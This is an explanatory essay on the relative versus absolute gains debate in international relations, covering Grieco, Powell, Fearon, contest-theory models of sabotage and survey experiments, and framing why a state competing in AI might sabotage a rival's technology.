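# Relative gains, absolute gains and the incentive to sabotage a rival's technology

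## The question and the ideas behind it

A government that competes with another in artificial intelligence (AI) can spend additional money on improving its own AI, through more researchers, computer chips or electricity, or on setting back its rival's. Setting back the rival adds nothing to what the government itself has, so it looks like waste unless the government has some reason to care what the rival has. There are several such reasons in international politics, and scholars disagree about how strong they are.

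Two bodies of research bear on the choice. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s over whether states care about how much they gain or how much they gain compared with others. Economists have studied competitions in which a competitor can get ahead either by working harder or by harming a rival. Researchers in one field seldom draw on the other. For instance, Chowdhury and Gürtler's (2015) survey of the economic research, *Sabotage in Contests*, leaves out political science.

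### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose that states A and B can sign a trade deal worth 10 to A and 15 to B, and that neither gets anything without it. A state's *absolute gain* is how much better off it is than before, which is 10 for A and 15 for B. Its *relative gain* is its own gain minus its rival's, which is −5 for A and +5 for B. Both states can have positive absolute gains, but the relative gains of two states always add up to zero, so one can improve its relative gain only if the other's falls.

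If A's government cares only about absolute gains, it signs, but if it cares only about relative gains, it refuses and would prefer a much poorer deal that gave A 6 and B 4. Real governments presumably care about both.

Harming B also looks different on the two measures. Suppose the deal has gone through and A can spend 1 to destroy 6 of B's 15, leaving both states with 9. A's absolute gain falls from 10 to 9, but its relative gain rises from −5 to 0. The sabotage therefore leaves A slightly worse off on the first measure and much better off on the second, provided B does not retaliate.

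### Anarchy and two theories about it

The usual explanation of why A might mind B's larger share starts from *anarchy*. In international relations, the word means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them, not chaos. A firm whose supplier cheats can go to court, and a householder who hears a burglar can call the police, but a state has nobody comparable to turn to. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) pointed out that states cannot hand over final control of their conduct to a higher power, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Oye also noted that arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces have all come about under anarchy. Anarchy alone therefore does not settle how states will behave, and two theories draw different conclusions from it.

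*Neorealism*, or structural realism, is the theory that anarchy makes states guard their power relative to others, which limits cooperation. Kenneth Waltz gave it its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). As Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumes that states are the main actors in a system with no higher authority, and that they want above all to survive. From this he deduces that they will care greatly about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals, because the advantage makes survival more likely, though not certain. On this view, A has to ask what B will do with its extra 5, since B can turn wealth into weapons. Neorealists still allow for some cooperation. Waltz, for example, expects states to form alliances against a common danger.

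*Neoliberal institutionalism* is the theory that states seek mainly absolute gains and that repeated dealings and institutions can sustain cooperation under anarchy. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* describes the theory's central problem as whether and how states might cooperate for mutual advantage with no government above them. *The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and *After Hegemony*, by Robert Keohane, both published in 1984, did much to establish the theory. *After Hegemony* accepts the realist assumption that states are rational egoists but argues that realist pessimism about cooperation does not follow from it. The argument relies heavily on institutions, which give governments information about one another and make agreements easier to reach and promises easier to believe.

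For Keohane, governments cooperate when they adjust policies that would otherwise clash. He distinguished this from harmony, in which each government's selfish policy happens to suit the others. He also used alliances to argue against the realists. If states can trust a shared interest enough to fight side by side, he saw no reason why shared interests should matter only when there is an enemy to face.

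Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the neoliberals had misread anarchy. They took it to mean that nobody enforces promises, so the main danger in any deal is a partner who cheats. Grieco stressed that nobody protects states either, so a partner can keep every promise and still come out of the deal strong enough to be a threat. In his formula for what a state wants, the coefficient k represents the strength of this worry. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, thought Grieco's article must be one of the most cited of recent years in the field.

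In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) observed that most scholars traced the debate over relative and absolute gains to different assumptions about what states want. In his own model, the concern with relative gains comes from what force can do. Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, criticizes the debate more harshly. He says the two camps assume different preferences and then argue as though they disagreed about facts, so evidence cannot settle the dispute. He adds that anarchy is constant and so cannot explain why states cooperate at some times and fight at others.

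Miller also holds that whenever states bargain over something worth fighting for, they are dividing a fixed quantity, so every gain is relative. His example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed their existing border. Whatever goodwill followed, India had settled for less than it wanted. This argument is persuasive for land, but it fits the deal between A and B less well. They have 25 units to share if they sign and nothing if they don't, so both lose by walking away, even if they disagree over the split. Miller's complaint about assumptions is harder to answer. If some states care about a gap more than others do, or care more at some times, a theory ought to explain why.

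### The prisoner's dilemma

Both camps used the same game, the *prisoner's dilemma*, to make their arguments. In Keohane's version, a prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately. If neither confesses, each spends thirty days in prison. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year, even though they would have served only thirty days if both had stayed silent.

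Two states that would both benefit from limiting their weapons can be in the same position. Call silence "cooperate" and confession "defect", and score the outcomes from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. A's score comes first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A therefore doesn't need to guess what B will do, a feature of the single-round game that Powell (1994) singles out in *Anarchy in international relations theory*. The standard definition of a prisoner's dilemma also requires that steady cooperation earn each player more than taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs meet that condition, since steady cooperation earns 3 per round and taking turns earns an average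 of 2.5, from 4 in one round and 1 in the next.

The neoliberal case rests on what happens when the same players meet repeatedly. In *How to Promote Cooperation*, Axelrod recalls that he came to the game through a worry about nuclear war, because it seemed to capture the tension between what is good for one and what is good for all. One strategy for the repeated game is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose B plays Tit for Tat and A defects once. A gets 4 instead of 3 in that round. In the next round B defects in return while A cooperates again, so A gets 1 instead of 3. A has gained 1 in the first of these rounds and lost 2 in the second. If A values the next round at a fraction d of the present one, A does better by cooperating whenever 2d is greater than 1, or d is greater than one half. Axelrod (2000) calls this influence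 of later rounds the shadow of the future and regards it as a basis for cooperation even among egoists.

The argument depends, however, on both sides expecting further rounds. If both know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. Miller raises the grimmer difficulty that if one side can eliminate the other, there is no second round and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

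It also matters whether the numbers represent absolute or relative gains. If they are absolute gains, both states do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. If each state instead cares only about the difference between its score and its rival's, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0 to each state, while a lone defector gets +3 and its victim −3. Repeating the game then no longer gives the states a reason to cooperate, because neither gains by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

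### Contests, sabotage and denial

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that "defects" to get ahead may be building more for itself or wrecking what the other side has built. Economists distinguish these two actions in the theory of contests. In a *contest*, competitors spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler list sports, lobbying, patent races and war among the examples.

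*Productive effort* is spending that improves one's own performance. *Sabotage* is a deliberate and costly act that lowers a rival's performance. In an example from the same survey, the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen in the 1890s to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed.

In the basic model, a competitor's expected payoff is the value of the loser's prize, plus the chance of winning times the difference between the winner's and loser's prizes, minus the costs of effort and sabotage. Effort and sabotage both raise the chance of winning. The costs of sabotage can include carrying it out, hiding it and being punished if it is discovered.

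Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from the pleasure some people take in destruction, and from punishment for breaking a norm, because a saboteur expects a material benefit. This matters for the debate between neorealists and neoliberals because a government that cares only about its absolute gain can still have a reason to harm a rival, if it is competing for a prize that only one of them can win. The competitors' chances of winning add up to one, so with two competitors, anything that lowers the rival's chance raises the government's own by the same amount.

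The survey's definition of sabotage is broad enough to include Microsoft employees who withheld information from colleagues because the company ranked them against one another. For states, it is useful to distinguish sabotage from *denial*, which means withholding goods, knowledge or access that a rival would otherwise obtain, without damaging what it already has. A government that uses export controls to stop its firms selling advanced chips to a rival is practising denial, whereas having the rival's chip factory wrecked would be sabotage. Either might set the rival back a year.

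### Positional goods

Much of what a country spends on AI may benefit it even if it comes second, so rivalry over AI is not a pure contest. The size of that benefit depends on what the country wants the technology for. A good is *positional* if its value depends on how much of it one has compared with others. One example is a place in the queue for the last concert tickets. Being fifth is valuable only because so few people are ahead, and if one of them leaves, everyone behind is better off.

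A warm coat, by contrast, keeps out the cold equally well whether or not the neighbours have coats, and ruining a neighbour's coat makes nobody warmer. Many goods have both kinds of value. A university degree may give its holder useful knowledge however many other people have one, and it also gives the holder an advantage over other job applicants, which shrinks as more people graduate.

Keohane took the term "positional goods" from the economist Fred Hirsch and applied it to governments. He wrote that governments that want such goods, including high status, may resist even a mutually beneficial arrangement if it helps others more than themselves. He did not think this explained all discord over trade. Governments also face pressure to protect industries that lose from imports, and this protection shifts the costs of adjustment onto other countries even when no government is thinking about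 rank.

A technology can be positional in one use and not in another, so each use has to be judged separately. Suppose that one AI system can pick out tumours in medical scans and military vehicles in satellite pictures. Patients in country A are no worse off when hospitals in country B install it too, and may be better off if doctors in B learn something from using it. The military use is positional, because part of the system's value to A's commanders is that they can see B's forces before B sees A's, and that part disappears once B has an equally good system.

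## Relative gains as something states want

Grieco treated concern about a partner's larger share as part of what states want. He called states "defensive positionalists" because he thought they cared most about defending their position relative to others. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he says their fundamental goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Such a state stays out of an arrangement, or leaves it, if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own gain would be large.

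### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed this as a utility function, a formula for how highly a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and the coefficient k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its absolute gain. The higher k is, the more a gap in the partner's favour reduces the deal's value to the state.

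In the trade deal that gives A 10 and B 15, the gap is 5. If k is 1, the deal is worth 10 − (1 × 5) = 5 to A, so A signs. If k is 3, it is worth 10 − (3 × 5) = −5, and A turns down a gain of 10 because B would get 15. A is indifferent when k is 2. In general, a state whose partner gains more will sign only if k is smaller than its own gain divided by the gap.

The formula also shows how much a state values harming a partner. It can be rearranged as U = (1 + k)V − kW, so a one-unit loss to the partner is worth k/(1 + k) times as much to the state as a one-unit gain of its own. This ratio is called the positional weight (λ).

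The word "defensive" fits the formula less well. B's utility from the same deal is 15 + 5k, or 30 when k is 3, so B gains exactly as much utility from being ahead as A loses from being behind. A purely defensive state would accept a smaller gain to close a gap but not to widen a lead. Grieco did say that gaps against a state matter more to it than gaps in its favour, but the formula uses the same k for both.

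Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies, but to vary. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his argument, lists the conditions that change it. k is lower for long-term allies facing a common enemy. It is higher for a state in relative decline, or one whose partner could easily turn its gains into military capabilities. These conditions partly answer Miller's complaint that participants in the debate never explained why states mind a gap more at some times than at others.

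A high k also weakens the neoliberal argument from repeated play. In the prisoner's dilemma scored from 4 to 1, suppose that mutual cooperation now gives A 3 and B 3.5, while mutual defection still gives each 2. If k is 3, A values mutual cooperation at 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than 2. A then prefers mutual defection, so the threat of future defection cannot make A cooperate, however long the game goes on. Grieco called this situation "amended deadlock".

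### The Tokyo Round

In *Cooperation among Nations*, Grieco (1990) tested his argument on trade between the United States and the European Community. In the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979, governments negotiated six codes on non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to imports other than import taxes. The codes covered how customs officers value goods, import licences, government purchasing, technical standards, subsidies, and anti-dumping duties, which governments charge on goods that foreign firms sell unfairly cheaply. Grieco studied how the codes worked from 1980 to 1987, looking at whether governments obeyed them, how they settled disputes and how they wrote further rules.

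This was a hard test for his theory. The Americans and most Western Europeans were military allies, so k should have been low. They also expected to keep trading for decades, and they had an institution to oversee the codes. Neoliberals would therefore expect them to cooperate well, and would attribute any failure to cheating or the fear of it. Grieco concluded instead that states often fail to cooperate because they fear a joint venture will benefit their partners more, even if everyone gains from it.

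That fear is hard to tell apart from other motives. Suppose that opening government contracts to foreign bidders would save money in both the United States and Europe but bring more new orders to American firms than to European ones. A European government might vote against the change in Geneva because it worried about the gap, or because it wanted to protect a domestic telephone manufacturer that would lose its best customer. Keohane had already pointed out that governments face pressure of this second kind even when they don't care about rank.

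### Lieshout's objections

Lieshout called the formula an important innovation but thought Grieco had left out the status quo, meaning what happens if there is no deal. A state threatened with certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Gaining more than a partner is also no reason to sign a deal if the state would do better without it.

Suppose that A and B will each lose 20 to an enemy unless they sign their deal, which is still worth 10 to A and 15 to B. With k at 3, A values the deal at −5 and the alternative at −20, so it signs. The formula would wrongly lead A to refuse only if A compared the deal with zero. If A measures both payoffs against the no-deal outcome, A gains 30 and B gains 35, and the formula gives 30 − 15 = 15, so A still signs. The objection therefore does less damage to the formula than to Grieco's verbal rule, under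 which a state refuses whenever its partner gains more.

Lieshout also showed that the rule and the formula can give different results. In his example, one state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the first state refuses because it would fall behind by 35. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Grieco had introduced k to show that cooperation was harder than neoliberals believed, but in this example the formula makes it easier than his verbal rule does. The same happens when the gap is small. Under the formula, a state that gains 10 while its partner gains 11 would refuse only if k were above 10.

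The state barely accepts in this example, and would refuse if k were 0.72. But even a narrow acceptance departs from the rule, which predicts refusal whenever the partner gains more. The formula predicts refusal only when k is high enough, and Grieco gave no way to measure k, so someone who observes a refusal can always conclude afterwards that k must have been high.

Lieshout added that differences in capabilities make states less sensitive to gaps in gains. This seems plausible when the differences are extreme. The United States, for example, would have little to fear from a treaty that gave Luxembourg the larger gain.

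### Keohane's reply and Fearon's objection

Keohane and Lisa Martin (1995) answered the realists during an exchange with Mearsheimer. They called relative gains a "muddled question" and considered the divide between security and economic issues illusory. They concluded that institutions sometimes matter, and that social scientists should find out how and under what conditions.

That position can hold even when k is above zero. Suppose that k is 3 and B offers A 1 of its 15 units. A now gets 11 and B gets 14, so the gap shrinks to 3 and A values the deal at 11 − 9 = 2. A signs, and B keeps 14 units that it would otherwise have lost. An equal split of 12.5 each would leave no gap, so A would accept it however high k is. States that worry about relative gains can thus still cooperate if they can divide the benefits and trust each other to hand over the agreed share. An institution that records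 each state's gains would help with both. Cooperation is harder when the benefits cannot be divided or handed back, as with knowledge of how to build a weapon.

Fearon (2018) objects in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that anarchy would not be tragic if states cared only about the gap between them. Realists often call it a tragedy because states that want only to be safe end up poorer and less secure than they need be. But the relative gains of two states add up to zero, so if the states cared about nothing else, nothing could make both worse off at once. Even if they ruined each other equally, neither would lose anything it cared about. They would have no reason to regret an arms race or to sign a treaty against sabotage.

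This objection does not apply to Grieco's states. If both have the same k, their utilities add up to V + W, because the gap lowers one state's utility by exactly as much as it raises the other's. With k at 3, the trade deal is worth −5 to A and 30 to B, which add up to 25, the same as the total payoff. These states therefore lose something together when a deal fails. A realist who wants to argue that anarchy leaves states worse off has to assume that they care about absolute gains as well. In Fearon's model, the losses come from the arms that states buy to deter each other, which make living in peace less attractive.

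### An evolutionary explanation

*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2015) suggests that selection could lead states to want to be ahead when there are few competitors. In its model, players meet in pairs and either accept a peaceful division of a prize of size 1 or fight for all of it. The more a player spends on a fight, the better its chance of winning.

When two players of equal strength fight over a prize worth 1, each spends 0.25 for an even chance of winning and so expects to end up with 0.25. If they care only about their own payoffs, each should therefore accept any peaceful share of 0.25 or more. Konrad and Morath ask which rule for accepting or fighting would survive if players with higher payoffs than the rest became more common over time. A player can do better than the rest by earning more or by making others earn less, and in a small population the second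 method works well. The smallest share that a player accepts rises to one third in a population of four and to one half in a population of two.

In the two-player case, each side spends 0.5 on a fight, so together they use up the entire prize and can expect to gain nothing. A player offered 0.4 would still choose to fight, because peace would leave its rival with 0.6.

Selection in a population of n players produces a value of 1/(n − 2) for Grieco's k, which is 0.5 with four players and 0.125 with ten. Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), used a different argument and also found that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors.

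Konrad and Morath cite laboratory contests by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields in which stronger players often rejected an equal split and fought, although this cost them a good deal. Applying the model to countries requires a further argument, since states do not reproduce. Konrad and Morath suggest that governments keep successful policies, while unsuccessful governments fall or try something else. This favours relative gains only if a government's survival depends on how it compares with its neighbours. A government whose voters compare this year's wages with last year's would not face this pressure.

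### What survey experiments have found

Researchers can question a state's citizens, though not the state itself. Psychologists call it "Vladimir's choice" when someone gives something up in order to hurt a rival more. *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) retells the folk tale behind the name. God offers a peasant named Vladimir anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes, so that Ivan will lose both.

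By Grieco's formula, Vladimir should ask for gold if k is below 1 and for blindness in one eye if k is above 1. If he asks for 1 unit of gold, Ivan gets 2, and the outcome is worth 1 − k to Vladimir. If each eye counts as 1 unit, losing one eye while Ivan loses two is worth k − 1 to Vladimir.

Mutz and Kim did not expect most people to be like Vladimir. In December 2013 they asked 2,350 Americans from a nationally representative panel to rate a trade policy on a four-point scale. One group read that the United States would gain jobs and its trading partner would lose them, another that both would gain jobs, and a third that the United States would lose jobs and its partner would gain them.

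People cared a great deal about American jobs. Support was 69 per cent higher when the United States gained, and only 22 per cent favoured a policy that cost one American job and created 1,000 abroad. What happened to the partner made no difference on average. When the United States gained, mean support was 2.78 in one version and 2.74 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

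This average combines groups with opposite preferences. People who scored below the median on a measure of support for social hierarchy preferred the policy that benefited both countries, while those above the median preferred the one that hurt the partner. The half of the sample who thought that trade helps one country at another's expense also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. After controlling for views on hierarchy, their odds of giving a more favourable answer to the policy that helped both countries, relative to the one that hurt the partner, were about 44 per cent lower than those of the other half.

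Part of the difference may come from a misunderstanding. Respondents thought that the United States gained more when the other country lost jobs, although the stated American gain was the same. Some who seemed to want a relative gain may have believed that it came with a bigger absolute gain.

In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) found that people's concern with relative gains varied with their beliefs, their opponent and the situation. In one experiment, he asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. They were more willing to support it if the other country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Japan was an American ally and Russia was not, so these respondents may have been thinking more of economic competition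 than of military threats. But because the other country always gained more, the experiment could not show how much the gap itself mattered.

Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, designed an experiment to isolate the gap. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Some respondents considered removing limits on imports, which would benefit both countries. Others considered imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner. Within each group, about half also read that the partner's gain or loss would be larger than the American gain. The table gives mean support on a scale from 0 to 6.

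| Policy and partner | Without the extra information | Told that the partner's gain or loss is larger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits, unnamed country | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits, China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits, unnamed country | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

When both countries gained, people disliked China gaining more. The drop of 0.71 is about a third of a standard deviation, a moderate effect for a survey experiment. The drop for an unnamed country was less than half as large and could be due to chance. Even when told China would gain more, the average respondent stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Most people seem to mind a gap with China, but not enough to turn down the gain. They are much like a state whose k is above zero but too low for it to refuse the deal.

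The results for imposing limits are more relevant to sabotage. Support for the policy fell when respondents learned that China would lose more than the United States gained, whereas someone who cared only about relative gains would have liked it better. Yeung and Quek's explanation is that respondents wanted to come out ahead, but not by hurting foreigners badly. They suggest that these two motives may also have cancelled out in Mutz and Kim's average. When the partner was China, respondents who agreed that everyone should support their country even when it is wrong cared more about relative gains and less about foreigners.

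Yeung and Quek also describe an experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001), who varied the size of the relative gain, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Respondents favoured trade restrictions most when the United States fell behind a rich enemy. Mutz and Lee (2020), in *How Much is One American Worth?*, compared Americans with Canadians, whom they describe as less competitive, and found that competitive attitudes strengthened people's preference for their own country's workers. Concern with relative gains therefore seems to vary with the respondent and the other country involved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anarchy gives every state the same preference.

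Public opinion can still influence governments. A president who signs a deal that favours China risks losing votes, and Mutz and Kim note that both main candidates in the 2016 American election opposed major trade agreements. But the people who would order or approve sabotage are officials who have secret information and are responsible for defence, and the public's answers to a question about jobs or import limits are weak evidence of how those officials would choose. Someone reluctant to hurt Chinese workers may still be willing to sabotage a Chinese weapons laboratory.

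These experiments also cannot show whether people want relative gains for their own sake. Someone who hates being outdone by China would give the same answer as someone who expects China to spend its larger gain on warships. The second person would stop minding the gap if the warships posed no threat. That reasoning is closer to Powell's view that the concern with relative gains comes from the possible use of force.

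## Relative gains as a result of what force can do

A government that cares only about its own country's gain can still refuse a deal because its rival would gain more, if the rival could later use the difference to attack it. Powell built a formal model on this idea in 1991. The states in his model don't mind a gap as such, so their k in Grieco's formula would be zero. Powell explains why states sometimes care about relative gains and sometimes don't by differences in their circumstances, chiefly in how much it costs to fight.

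In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller compares this with how economists study firms. They assume that a firm wants profit whether it has many competitors or none. A wheat farmer sells at the market price and a monopoly railway charges far more than its costs, but economists don't need to assume that railway owners are greedier than farmers. Similarly, a state may worry about one neighbour's growth and ignore another's even though it wants the same things from both.

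### Powell's model

Two states deal with each other economically in successive rounds, and each can also attack the other. Fighting is costly, and a state that has gained more than its rival is more likely to win. Each state tries to get as much as it can for itself.

The economic game can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 4 to 1. When neither state can attack, the two can sustain cooperation, as in the earlier result, if each values the next round more than half as much as the present one.

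Suppose now that a state 3 points ahead is certain to win a war, that victory is worth 20 points to it, and that the loser drops out of the game for good. States that are level cannot defeat each other. If A cooperates in the first round and B defects, B leads by 4 to 1. If fighting uses up 8 points, B attacks and gains another 12. A is then out of the game and cannot punish the defection in the next round as it had planned. Since B can defect without fear of punishment, A can protect itself only by defecting from the start. B reasons in the same way about A, so both defect and get 2 points a round instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

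If fighting subtracts 25 from B's payoff, B would end up 5 worse off by attacking, so it leaves A alone. A survives to retaliate, and cooperation becomes possible again on the same terms as before. A still regrets having scored 1 instead of 3, but it has no further reason to care that B scored 4.

Anarchy is the same in both cases, so the cost of fighting must explain why cooperation fails in one and can succeed in the other. Powell could therefore treat many of the differences between neorealism and neoliberal institutionalism as special cases of a single model. His states behave much as neorealists expect when that cost is low and much as neoliberals expect when it is high.

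In Powell's model, states worry about relative gains and refuse to cooperate for the same reason, which is that a state can use force without losing much. A historian who found that two governments refused to trade and kept anxious records of each other's growth might therefore mistakenly conclude that the anxiety led to the refusal. According to Miller, Powell's 1994 review essay made the general point that scholars had been mistaking effects for causes.

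### The deal worth 10 and 15

In the game above, the dangerous lead comes from cheating, but the same reasoning applies to a partner that keeps every promise.

Take the trade deal that gives A 10 and B 15. Suppose that a lead of 5 allows B to seize 15 from A, which is everything A gained from the deal plus 5 it had before. The attack costs B an amount f.

| Cost of fighting (f) | B's total if it attacks | B's total if it does not | What B does | A's total if it signs | What A does |
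|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 15 | Attacks | −5 | Refuses |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | Keeps the peace | 10 | Signs |

If f is below 15, B attacks, so A expects a net loss of 5 and rejects the deal. If f is above 15, A signs and has no reason to mind B's larger share. When A refuses, B also loses, since it forgoes the 15 it would have received in peace.

Someone who watched A refuse could not tell whether A had a k of 3 or faced an f of 8. But if A fortifies its border and f rises from 8 to 20, A signs in Powell's model, while a state with a fixed k of 3 still refuses. Grieco let k vary with such circumstances, so he would probably also expect A to become more willing, but Powell derives the change from the cost of fighting.

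In Grieco's formula, every unit of the gap bothers A equally. In Powell's account, a gap may be harmless until it is large enough for B to win. If B needs a lead of 5 units to win and gives A 1 of its 15, its lead falls from 5 to 3. B can then no longer win, so A can safely sign even when fighting would do little damage.

This affects the value of harming B. Suppose the deal is already in force and f is 8. Destroying 1 unit of B's gain reduces the lead to 4 and saves A from losing 15. Gaining 1 more unit would also reduce the lead to 4, and A would have the extra unit, for a total benefit of 16. A's positional weight is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, although A cares only about its own payoff. Once the lead is 4, destroying another unit is worth nothing to A. If f is 20, destroying even the first unit is worth nothing, and the positional weight is zero.

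### Grieco's reply

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignored other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Powell answered by discussing what scholars can learn from trying different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints. He presented his work as part of a theory that draws on both realism and neoliberalism.

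The Tokyo Round codes are a useful case for judging this disagreement because war between the United States and its Western European allies was barely conceivable in the 1980s. On Powell's account, the two sides therefore had little reason to care which of them gained more. If Grieco read the case correctly, something other than the danger of attack made governments care. But if the Europeans were only protecting their own manufacturers, the case is not evidence against Powell's model.

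Another possible source of concern is that a strong state can use its strength without fighting. Suppose that A and B each hold half of a territory worth 100, and that a war for all of it would cost each of them 15. If B has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from war, which is less than the 50 it already holds. Powell (1996) linked the probability of war to this kind of comparison, because the gains from fighting are too small to cover its cost when the existing division of benefits is close to what states would expect to get by force.

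If B grows stronger and its chance of winning rises to 75 per cent, war is worth 60 to B and only 25 − 15 = 10 to A. A would therefore rather give up 10 of its 50 units than fight. Peace continues, but A loses a tenth of the territory because B grew. A government that foresaw this could reasonably object to the trade deal that made B stronger, even if it never expected an invasion.

### Arms, bargaining and the war constraint

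In Fearon's 2018 model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter the other side, can be used to take territory, and influence how the two states settle disputed issues.

Suppose the issues are worth 20 a year and the states divide them in proportion to their arms. Each has arms worth 10, so each gets 10 a year. If B spends 5 of its gain from the trade deal on weapons, it has 15 of the 25 units of arms and gets 12 a year, while A gets 8. A can restore the equal division by spending 5 of its own gain. The deal then leaves A with 5 and B with 10, after both have spent 5 on weapons without changing how the issues are divided.

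The states in Fearon's model would do better to agree not to build the weapons, but they can cooperate only as far as what he calls the war constraint allows. If both cut their arms too far, either could break the agreement, arm heavily and conquer the other. The level of arms at which this becomes worthwhile depends on how good peace is for the states, which in turn depends on how much they spend on arms.

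Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extend Fearon's model, and their simplest version shows where the constraint comes from. Two equal states each have resources worth 1 per period, of which they spend a on arms. In peace they share equally some disputed issues worth s. Each values the next period at a fraction d of the present one. If peace lasts for ever, it is worth this much to each state:

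(1 − a + s/2) / (1 − d)

A state that attacks wins with probability p. The winner takes all the disputed issues and the loser's territory, which is worth t to it in each later period. It also keeps its own resources and no longer has to spend any of them on arms, since it has no rival left. Against this, it bears a cost of war, c, in every period. The loser gets nothing from then on. Attacking is therefore worth:

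1 − a + p × [s − c + d(1 + t)] / (1 − d)

A state prefers peace as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second. When victory is worth having at all, this means that:

p ≤ [d(1 − a) + s/2] / [s − c + d(1 + t)]

Suppose d is 0.9, a is 0.1, s is 0.2, t is 0.5 and c is 0.3. The right-hand side is 0.91/1.25, or about 0.73, so a state attacks only if its chance of winning is above about 73 per cent. The table shows how this threshold changes when one thing changes and the rest stay the same. For trade, the change is an added benefit of 0.1 per period that each state enjoys only in peace.

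| Change | Chance of winning above which a state attacks |
|---|---|
| No change | 73% |
| Both states spend 0.3 on arms instead of 0.1 | 58% |
| The loser's territory is worth 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 60% |
| War costs 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 87% |
| Peaceful trade brings each state 0.1 | 81% |

Fearon emphasises the effect of higher arms spending. A state that arms to deter its rival has less left to enjoy in peace, so a smaller chance of victory is enough to tempt it into war. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too. If an attacker had a 65 per cent chance of winning against an equally armed opponent, these two states could live in peace while each spent 0.1, but not while each spent 0.3.

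Fearon contrasts this with the usual account of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. In that account, neither state wants the other's land, but the dilemma arises because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Fearon's states can understand each other perfectly and still need expensive armies. The institutions that Keohane recommended would therefore help more by revealing a military build-up in time for the other side to respond than by clearing up misunderstandings about motives.

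Valuable territory tightens the constraint because conquest brings more. An oilfield keeps producing under a new owner, but a conqueror may find it harder to profit from a city of software engineers who can leave or refuse to work. Trade loosens the constraint by making peace more valuable, and may make conquest less attractive if a state can buy what it would otherwise have to seize. But the calculation in the table assumes both states gain equally from trade. If B gains more and spends the difference on weapons, its chance of winning may rise by more than the threshold does.

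A higher cost of war also makes each state less willing to attack deliberately, but it does not always make conflict less likely overall. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a bargaining game with this property. In that game, when the cost of conflict is low and moving first brings a large advantage, aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive. Otherwise, it makes the other more inclined to back down. The second reaction can also lead to conflict, because a government that expects its rival to back down may press a demand it would not be willing to fight over. If each government expects the other to back down, they may end up fighting.

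### When attackers have the advantage

An attacker's chance of winning depends partly on how many weapons each side has and partly on the offence–defence balance. Scholars have defined this balance by how easily states can conquer territory, whether the available weapons suit attackers or defenders, or how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. Bressler and colleagues define it broadly as everything, other than the number of weapons, that affects an attacker's chance of success.

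Technology only partly determines whether attacking is easier than defending. Better siege weapons help attackers because they make walls less useful, but how useful a tank is to an attacker depends on how the army organises it. Nazi Germany grouped tanks in independent divisions that raced ahead to encircle the enemy, whereas tanks that belonged to infantry divisions moved at the speed of the infantry. Defenders can build several lines, so that an attacker who breaks through one still has to face the next. Geography and nationalism also matter, so even a full understanding of a new weapon may not be enough to tell whether it favours attack.

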